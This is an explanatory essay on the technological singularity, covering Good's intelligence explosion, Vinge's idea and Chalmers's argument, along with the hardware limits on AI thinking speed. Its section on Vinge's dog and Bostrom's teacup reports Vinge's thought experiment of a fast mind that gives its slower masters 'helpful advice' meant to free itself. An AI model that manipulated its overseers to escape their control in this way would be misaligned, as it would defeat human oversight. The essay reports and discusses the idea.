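# The technological singularity and the long-run future of civilisations that think faster than humans

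## What is a technological singularity, and where does the idea come from?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which minds more capable than human ones begin to drive progress, and older models of human affairs stop applying. Most writers picture those minds as computers, though some have considered improved human brains or networks of people and machines that act as one. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named the idea in the early 1980s and wrote its best-known statement in 1993. The ideas behind it are older, and people now use the term for several independent claims.

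Vinge borrowed the word "singularity", which is used in both mathematics and physics. In mathematics, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value grows toward infinity, as 1/x does near x = 0. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where "our ability to predict the future would break down", as Stephen Hawking put it in a line quoted by the Long Now Foundation. Writers cause a good deal of confusion when they don't say whether they mean unbounded growth or failed prediction.

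### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

An early use of "singularity" to describe human history comes from an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) remembered his friend, one of the founders of game theory and computing, and mentioned a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to lead toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence and did not mention thinking machines. Because he used his own words, we can't tell which of the two men chose the phrase. Both would have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value.

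In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, say by switching off the power at strategic moments, he thought that humans, as a species, should feel greatly humbled. He does not discuss in the passage what such a machine might go on to build.

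The British statistician I. J. Good took up exactly that question. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, worked up talks he had given in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a footnote that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (Later writers mostly say "superintelligence", meaning a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every intellectual task.) His inference takes only a few lines, and it helps to spread it out:

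1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those better machines would be better designers in their turn, and the process would repeat. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.
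5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

The claim that such a machine could design better machines follows almost entirely from Good's definition. An explosion also requires that step to repeat, which Good left implicit; he said only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But a machine might design a slightly better successor, which then finds the next improvement harder, and the series could peter out. Whether it does depends on how large each improvement is and how quickly further improvements get harder, and Good's argument includes no estimate of either. A smaller gap is that Good compared his machine with any one person, while computers come from whole industries. A machine that beats every individual engineer could still make slower progress than all of them together, at least until someone runs a great many copies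 of it.

Good attached a condition to the "last invention" line, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition; organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, ends the sentence just before it. The same collection includes his estimate that computer pulses would probably come to repeat about a million times faster than the brain's, and his view that the machine would still have to do many things in parallel. Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He thought machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. He was nonetheless an enthusiast, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

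### Vinge's singularity

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. In an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a 900-word piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

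Vinge's evidence in *Omni* was a problem that novelists faced. To set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. Vinge also based a plot on this difficulty. In *Across Realtime*, a device seals people off from time, and when they come out, everyone else is gone and they have to work out what happened.

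Vinge (1993) made the fuller argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He described four routes to superhuman intellect. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, along with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge was confident partly because the other routes would remain open if one failed. But the routes are not fully independent, because by his own account all except the biological one rely on better computer hardware.

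Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification and thought they were probably easier than AI. The hardest development problems are already solved in people, so building on what a person can do ought to be simpler than working out what a person is and then making one. He guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His proposed projects included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), another version of the same essay, also discusses wiring computers to the brain, where even a 100-bit-per-second link would greatly help stroke victims limited to choosing from menus.

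Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why this would speed up progress. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each design through the survival or death of the animals that have it. A species evolves thick fur over many winters as individuals with thin fur die, whereas a cold person can imagine a coat. Because people can simulate possibilities in their heads, they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge argued that machines running the same kind of simulation much faster would open a similar gap between themselves and people.

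The analogy met resistance in September 1998, when members of the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea. A selection of their posts survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The economist Robin Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he raised two objections. First, progress had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years up to a century ago, while brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. The first objection seems weaker, because it shows only that things besides fast thinking can accelerate progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied to the second that computers might still have been too weak to matter and that their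 effect might begin only past some threshold. He could be right, but then the claim cannot be tested until computers reach that threshold.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in 1993 but disagreed with its view of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhuman minds, he argued, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. He also described a world in which the singularity fails to happen. Hardware stops improving because the design work has become too complex for people and nobody manages to automate it. The machines are very powerful, but none ever wakes up. Vinge wrote that people might look back on this as a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had forecast much the same in 1969, and had himself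 said that transhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 the term was so widely used that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

**Accelerating change** is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which allow people to date future inventions with fair precision. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, expanded on a law he had proposed under that name in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*: each advance supplies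 better tools for the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. In *Reinventing humanity* he put the doubling time of that rate at ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The sum is easy to reconstruct. Let the century's first decade run at twice the pace of 2000, the next at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times; then 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) comes to 20,460 years. (Smooth doubling, without the ten-year steps, gives nearer 15,000.)

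The figure is large but finite, and an exponential curve stays finite at every date, so Kurzweil's law contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. The law also depends on which technologies are included. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* suggests that he selected his examples and left out technologies that broke the law, though a reply on the same page fairly points out that this charge needs specific cases.

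**The intelligence explosion** is Good's idea. In Yudkowsky's version, the core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress moves from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* later separated explosions that need only better AI software from those that also need better chip technology, and from those that need AI to improve chip production too.

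**The event horizon** is the meaning of "singularity" that Yudkowsky credits to Vinge and regards as the original. Its core claim is that smarter minds will make a future different in kind from one that just has better gadgets. The strong claim is that you must be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to predict it, much as you must play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to predict its next move.

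Yudkowsky's label fits Vinge only in part. Vinge told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview archived by Elon University, that he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But in his 1993 essay he also called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, which is Good's idea, and by 1998 he was claiming only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. One contributor to the 1998 exchange, Michael Lorrey, objected that a horizon recedes as the traveller advances, so nobody would ever reach the singularity. In a reply preserved by Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human would see it that way. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" implies that the same traveller comes out the other side. It seems odd, for example, to describe a child as merely an enhanced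 embryo.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends the historical growth of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. If the strong horizon claim holds, the forecast is worthless, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. If the strong explosion claim holds, the forecast greatly underestimates the speed of change.

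Accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which no one can predict the future could each happen without the others. Progress could double every decade because more scientists had better instruments, with people still doing all the thinking. An explosion could follow fifty years of stagnation if one laboratory's program began to redesign itself. It need not make outcomes unpredictable, since if the program only played chess, spectators could not predict its moves but would still know who was going to win. The horizon could also arrive without rapid economic growth. In the posts of Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities, a future no novelist could write about, while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national product.

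### Vinge's bets of 1998

In the same exchange, Hanson grew exasperated because he had hoped to examine a definite theory. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. This is a little harsh, but it is right about the concept's scope. Vinge had strong opinions on how soon and how fast the change would come, but his definition doesn't specify either. For planning purposes, he sorted the possibilities into three classes. In the first, the singularity doesn't happen or nobody can recognise it; in the second, it comes as a hard takeoff; and in the third, it comes as a soft takeoff. He didn't define the takeoffs. In common use, a hard takeoff is an abrupt leap from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a soft takeoff is gradual enough for society to follow.

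Vinge then said how he would bet, though he called betting "really foolish", and he ranked particular scenarios rather than the three classes. According to Finney and colleagues, he thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning one that arises among great numbers of small linked processors. The second was no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification and "Metaman" tied for third. Metaman is a name for humanity and its technology working as one giant organism, and Vinge expected it to bring a very gentle takeoff.

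He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how much more likely he thought each outcome was than the next. Still, the man most closely associated with the singularity ranked its failure to happen as the second most likely outcome. The list doesn't name stand-alone AI, which he thought had a high chance of a hard takeoff.

In the gentle scenario, the singularity may already have happened. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version had happened centuries ago. Sullivan similarly argued that firms, markets and written law already let people build things no single mind can grasp, such as a Boeing 747. Vinge himself, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If this collective ability counts as a singularity, the term loses most of its meaning, because progress through firms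 and markets is the ordinary kind that Vinge contrasted with superhuman minds in 1993.

### Words for fast minds

Another route, brain emulation, came up in 1998. A brain emulation is a program that reproduces the working of a particular human brain and can run at different speeds. People on the Extropians list called such a program an upload. Vinge liked the idea because it copies a design that already works, and so avoids most arguments that machine intelligence is impossible.

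The speedup factor is how many times faster than a human a mind thinks. At a factor of 1,000, a mind does nearly 17 minutes of human thinking in one second. Subjective time measures duration by how much thinking a mind does rather than by the clock, so at that factor a calendar day holds about 2.7 subjective years. An emulation that was faster than its original but otherwise the same would have only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind. He told the list that minds that were only faster would not become much greater within themselves, although they would already be a form of superhumanity to the outside world.

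## How much faster than people could machines think, and would speed make them smarter?

Writers on the singularity often imagine a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. They get the figure by comparing the speeds of brain and computer parts, as Good did when he estimated future electronic pulse rates. The arithmetic is right, but a whole mind can run far more slowly than its parts. AI systems in 2026 write between ten and several hundred times faster than people speak, and many still take longer than a person to begin a reply.

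### Where the million comes from

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, fire at most a few hundred times a second. A processor running at two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, while signals in electronics and optical fibre can approach the speed of light, which is 300 million metres a second, or 2.5 million times faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists advantages of ten million times for components and about two million times for communication. "A millionfold" is a round and fairly cautious version of these numbers.

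The first ratio is an odd measure of thinking speed, though. Neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. Using that rate instead of the peak raises the processor's advantage to a factor of several hundred million, although it doesn't change how fast people think.

The brain makes up for its slow parts by using a vast number of them at once. The same paper puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at about 10¹⁴. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that the whole brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. At the lower estimate, a processor that did one operation per cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would need 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, to do what a brain does in one second.

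Chip designers close this gap by packing thousands of arithmetic units onto each chip. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip company Nvidia, assumes that a current chip performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which roughly matches the lower estimate for a brain. A millionfold speedup would then take about 440,000 chips, or 4.4 million on the higher estimate, if they all worked on one mind and never had to wait for one another.

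These estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers then were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally assumed, in which case those computers could have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

### Why a fast clock doesn't make a fast mind

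A chip also spends many cycles on each step of thought. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. At 45 tokens a second, a typical rate for a leading model, a processor running at two billion cycles a second goes through 44 million cycles for every token. The brain needs far fewer steps. Someone who reacts to a light in a fifth of a second has had time for at most 40 neuron firings in a row.

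Most of a chip's delay comes from moving data. To produce one token, a standard language model uses all of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the chip has to fetch them from memory each time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) turns this into a simple ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, the model can produce at most 29 tokens a second, no matter how fast the chip does arithmetic. The survey applies the same calculation to phones, where a model compressed to 4 gigabytes can produce at most about 19 tokens a second.

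Engineers can divide the weights among many chips, which then fetch their shares simultaneously. But the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin. In the model that Davies and colleagues use, the time for each token is

time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time

One estimate assumes that each layer of the network requires three exchanges between chips, each taking 1.5 millionths of a second in large systems. In a network of 100 layers, these exchanges add up to 450 millionths of a second per token. That delay alone would limit the network to about 2,200 tokens a second, even if arithmetic and memory access took no time.

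*Inference economics of language models* (2025) also concludes that network delay constrains large installations more than memory bandwidth does. It suggests that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a model's size, so making a model smarter by making it larger also makes it slower. If a model with 8 billion weights produces 400 tokens a second, one with 70 billion would produce about 135 and one with 405 billion about 56.

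Davies and colleagues think hardware could easily provide one user with more than 2,000 tokens a second. They argue that getting past 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts held in memory, or new methods that produce several tokens at once. They calculated these limits rather than measuring them, and they left out software delays, so real systems would probably fall short of them. The limits apply only to the present kind of language model. A machine that stored its weights beside its arithmetic units, roughly as the brain does, could escape some of them.

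Heat would also limit a machine's speed. The brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that used the same energy per operation and ran a million times faster would draw 20 megawatts, about as much as a small town. Its designers would want to pack the parts closely to shorten the distance signals travel, but a smaller machine has less surface through which to shed heat. Better engineering can reduce the energy per operation, but only down to a limit set by physics.

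### How fast AI systems are now

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the earlier model generates 45 to 49 tokens a second. At 45 tokens a second, it fills about four A4 pages a minute. The count includes the tokens a model writes while reasoning as well as those in its answer, according to the firm's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.

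It is hard to say how this compares with a person. GPT-6 Astra's 45 tokens a second is about 34 words, and people speak roughly two and a half words a second, so by word count the model is about 13 times faster. Another approach is to compare information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the overall output of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion bits a second. The lower figure is an average over activities such as typing, speaking and solving a Rubik's cube. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay on reaction speeds, equates 10 bits with one token drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024. On that conversion, a person produces about one token a second, and GPT-6 Astra is about 45 times faster.

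But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the 10-bit figure is contentious. It reports that speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, because speakers of faster languages convey less per syllable. Using 39 bits instead of 10 reduces the machine's advantage to a factor of about 12, close to the result from counting words. Both conversions treat every token as equally informative, which overstates the machine's advantage because a reader can guess many of the tokens in ordinary text.

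Some systems are much faster. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens a second for a new coding model in February 2026. In October 2024 he had shown a model with 70 billion weights running at 2,000 tokens a second on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. By word count, those rates are about 300 and 600 times the speed of speech. Willison also noted that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a faster mode of Claude Opus 4.6. A millionfold speedup over speech would need about 3.3 million tokens a second, more than 300 times the level that Davies and colleagues think would require new methods.

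Chatbots are slower to react than people, however, according to *Ultra Instinct*. It puts the delay before a typical chatbot's first token at about half a second and concludes that chatbots can react once or twice a second, while people in conversation adjust to each other five to ten times a second. Its author works for the robot company 1X and ends the piece by recruiting for it, so he has a reason to stress the gap, but most people who have talked to a voice assistant will recognise it.

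A model takes far longer to start answering when it reasons first. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra starts its answer after 3 seconds at its lowest effort setting and after 200 seconds at its highest. It takes between 3.1 and 19.2 minutes to finish an average task in the firm's tests. A single speedup factor could describe a brain emulation, which would speed up all of a person's abilities together, but not GPT-6 Astra, which writes far faster than a person and reacts more slowly.

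### One fast mind or many slow ones

The same hardware can run one copy of a model quickly or many copies slowly. Davies and colleagues calculated both speeds for a model with 405 billion weights on 128 chips. The chips could generate 776 tokens a second for a single user. If they served as many users as their memory allowed, they could generate 337,000 tokens a second in total, but only 28 for each user. That is about 12,000 copies, each running at less than a twentieth of the single copy's speed. The total is much higher because the chips can fetch each weight once and use it for many copies.

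Whoever owns the chips can therefore choose between running more copies and running each one faster, so a high total output doesn't show how quickly any one copy thinks. Adding copies is also much easier than speeding one up. In the same calculations, going from 8 chips to 128 raised a single user's speed only ninefold, from 86 tokens a second.

Copies help most when a job splits into independent pieces. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish the job more than ten times sooner. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The paper argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, since it can work through the group's tasks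 one after another and needs no meetings. Groups benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

In the discussion below the guide, one participant used history to argue that extra minds add very little. He compared four lists of important advances with the growth of science and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't read, recognise or pass on most of what their colleagues discover. He hadn't published the analysis, and his figure for the growth in the number of scientists was a guess.

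A physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, gave another explanation. The field's first experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but each later one was harder because somebody had already done the easy ones. He also doubted that science could keep up today's pace with only as many scientists as there were in the 1700s.

Which of them is right matters a good deal for fast minds. If organisation is the bottleneck, one very fast mind could avoid that limit because it would have no colleagues to keep up with. If the easy discoveries are gone, a fast mind would face the same harder problems as everyone else, only sooner.

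### Vinge's dog and Bostrom's teacup

Vinge introduced weak superhumanity, which comes from speed alone, with a thought experiment. In it, you are locked in your house with only a narrow data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, he argued, you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at that speed one week is about 19,000 subjective years.

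Vinge then imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it any human insight. He plainly thought not, and it's hard to disagree, since a dog can't follow a proof however long it has. But the example shows only that speed can't supply an ability that a mind lacks altogether. Humans, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn and build on it, and a thousand years of human thought has produced a great deal. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. A sped-up human might be able to rewire its own mind.

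In his 2014 book, Bostrom divided superintelligence into speed, collective and quality superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, which is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. Another EA Forum entry defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, which corresponds to Vinge's strong superhumanity.

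Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's examples of the first form. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly right, since four hours at the lower speed is about four and a half subjective years, and eight hours at the higher speed is a little over 900.

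Bostrom was less precise with his best-known image, in which a friend drops a teacup and a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's watches it fall for several hours. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be 75 minutes for the fast mind. The cup would have to fall nearly six metres to take three subjective hours. The fast mind would still have time to order a replacement, as Bostrom suggests, but it would then wait subjective years for the delivery. It would also have to wait for experiments, so the doctoral thesis would be more practical in a field that doesn't need them, such as mathematics or philosophy.

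Bostrom thought the three forms could eventually achieve the same things, though they differ in what they can do directly, because each could build the others. This is the best reason to think that speed alone matters. An emulation with a thousand subjective years could spend them learning how to make a better mind. The argument fails if human-level minds cannot find a better design however long they work, or if the search depends on slow experiments.

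### Hutter's speed explosion

Hutter distinguished between a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, and an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. People tend to conflate the two. He argued that the first can happen without the second, and he imagined a society of software minds living in a virtual world to show how.

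Suppose engineers use faster computers to speed up the minds and surroundings in that world equally. Neither the inhabitants nor people outside would see anyone become more intelligent. The inhabitants would notice only that the universe outside seemed to slow down. To people outside, events in the virtual world would become too fast to follow. They might record them and play them back in slow motion for a while, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter thought they would eventually see only something like noise, partly because efficiently compressed information looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code.

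If only the minds speed up, each has more time to reflect on every observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less new information per hour of its own thinking. If only the surroundings speed up, a mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to digest it. If the engineers use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, no individual becomes smarter. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems smarter than an ant, though Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

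Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to find, and a perfect player gains nothing from a faster brain. Perfect chess also exists in theory, but the search is far too large to complete, so extra speed brings a player closer to perfect play without ever reaching it. If real life resembles these games and humans are already fairly near the maximum, people could watch a superintelligent society in slow motion and understand it. Hutter doubted that humans are so near the maximum. "Humans are not faster but more intelligent than dogs", he wrote, and he saw no good reason for intelligence to stop increasing at the human level.

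Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence is useful, but it can make speed sound less important than it is. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and many of those environments limit the time available. A chess player who thinks twice as fast plays better with the same minutes on the clock, and a company that designs a product in a week beats one that takes a year. By his definition, speed is part of intelligence whenever there is a deadline. He also acknowledges that a sped-up agent makes more intelligent decisions per unit of its environment's time.

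### What a millionfold speedup buys

How much speed helps also depends on how quickly problems get harder as they grow. Suppose a problem is made up of yes-or-no choices, only one combination works, and the only way to find it is to try them all. With *n* choices there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A machine that is *k* times faster can handle log₂ *k* more choices in the same time, which is just under 20 more for a machine that is a million times faster.

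A computer that tests a billion combinations a second needs about 37 years to try every combination of 60 yes-or-no choices. A machine a million times faster needs 19 minutes, but with 20 more choices it needs 38 years. The same speedup helps even less in chess. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line could look not quite four moves further ahead, counting both sides' moves.

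If the slow computer had a rule that correctly settled half of the 80 choices in advance, it would have only 40 left to search and would finish in 18 minutes. The rule shortens the search more than the millionfold speedup does, and finding rules like it is much of what people mean by intelligence.

How much speed helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows in proportion to the size, as it does in reading, a mind a million times faster gets through a million times as much in the same time. If it grows with the cube of the size, as in some common calculations, the faster mind can take on problems 100 times larger. Speed helps least with problems that have to be solved by brute force.

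### How far longer reasoning helps today's models

Tests of AI models give some evidence of how much extra thinking helps. OpenAI offers five settings for how much effort GPT-6 Astra puts into a problem, and Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in science, coding, knowledge and office work, at each setting.

| Effort setting | Tokens written (millions) | Minutes per task | Score |
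|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 18.2 | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 25.6 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 32.3 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 54.3 | 19.2 | 57 |

Each doubling of the tokens raises the score by about 11 points between low and medium effort, about 6 between medium and high, and less than 2 between high and maximum.

The table also shows that the model takes about six times as long at maximum effort as at low effort. If faster hardware sped up every part of the process sixfold, users could get the 57-point answer in the three minutes or so they now wait for the 43-point one, and the model would seem distinctly smarter to them. A further sixfold speedup would cut the wait to about half a minute, but if the model used that speed to think for longer instead, it would gain few points on this trend.

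This result comes from one model on one set of tests, and the index has a ceiling of 100. If the remaining questions are much harder than the rest, two more points could be a larger advance than they seem. Hutter made a similar point about chess. As a program approaches perfect play, its skill seems to level off on one scale but rise toward infinity on another that measures how little room for improvement remains.

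A model can also use computing time to run several chains of reasoning in parallel. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines both this approach and lengthening each chain. It warns that very long sequences can make a model's performance worse, although its own experiments stopped at 8,192 tokens and showed little sign of this.

Improving a model can help more than having it think for longer. In coding tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62 against 55 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using a third as many tokens. On an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 but used 27,000 tokens per task, while Fable used 78,000. If both models wrote at the same rate, Astra would spend about a third as long writing.

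## How could faster minds cause progress to run away?

Good assumed that a machine able to design a better machine would set off a continuing series of improvements. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have since tried to work out under what conditions it would. In most of their models, progress runs away if each round of improvement makes the next one sufficiently quicker or larger. In several, progress reaches infinity on a definite date. If each round must take some minimum time, progress stays finite but can still be extremely fast.

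### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" was his name for superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

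1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also added "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

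He argued that there will be AI because the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers ought to be able to produce it too.

Getting from AI to AI+ depends on how people made the AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates intelligent beings, but it isn't extendible, because parents don't have cleverer children by getting better at it. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Training a program on data looks more promising, because engineers can add data, enlarge the program or change how it learns. But if the first human-level AI comes from a method that can't go beyond the human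 level, the step to AI+ fails.

Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires extending the method repeatedly, and Chalmers, like Good, had the machines do this themselves. His argument also needed what he called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, on some agreed scale, the 50th machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

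The proportionality thesis is the weakest part of the argument, since nobody has built a series of AI systems, each designed by the one before, and measured the gains. Even if the thesis holds, the argument doesn't establish whether each round of design takes a decade or an afternoon.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

In 1993, Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Ray Solomonoff had already presented a simple model of this idea in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), where he considered what would happen once machines could take over the work of improving machines. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the reasoning clearly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

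Computer speeds have doubled at fairly regular intervals, a trend closely tied to Moore's law. Suppose each doubling takes two years of research, and AI researchers running on the computers take over the work. After the first two years the computers are twice as fast, so the researchers are too, and they get through the next two years' worth of research in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

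2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the model reaches infinite speed at the end of the fourth year. Yudkowsky popularised the same calculation in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, in which computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work.

When Hanson quoted the passage two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not as a forecast. He said that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever, or assuming that AI researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones. He also thought the model too pessimistic in one respect, because it considered faster minds but not smarter ones.

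The infinity depends on the series continuing for ever. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The first five doublings go ahead as before, but the sixth, which would have taken about three weeks, takes a month, and so does every later one.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
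|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
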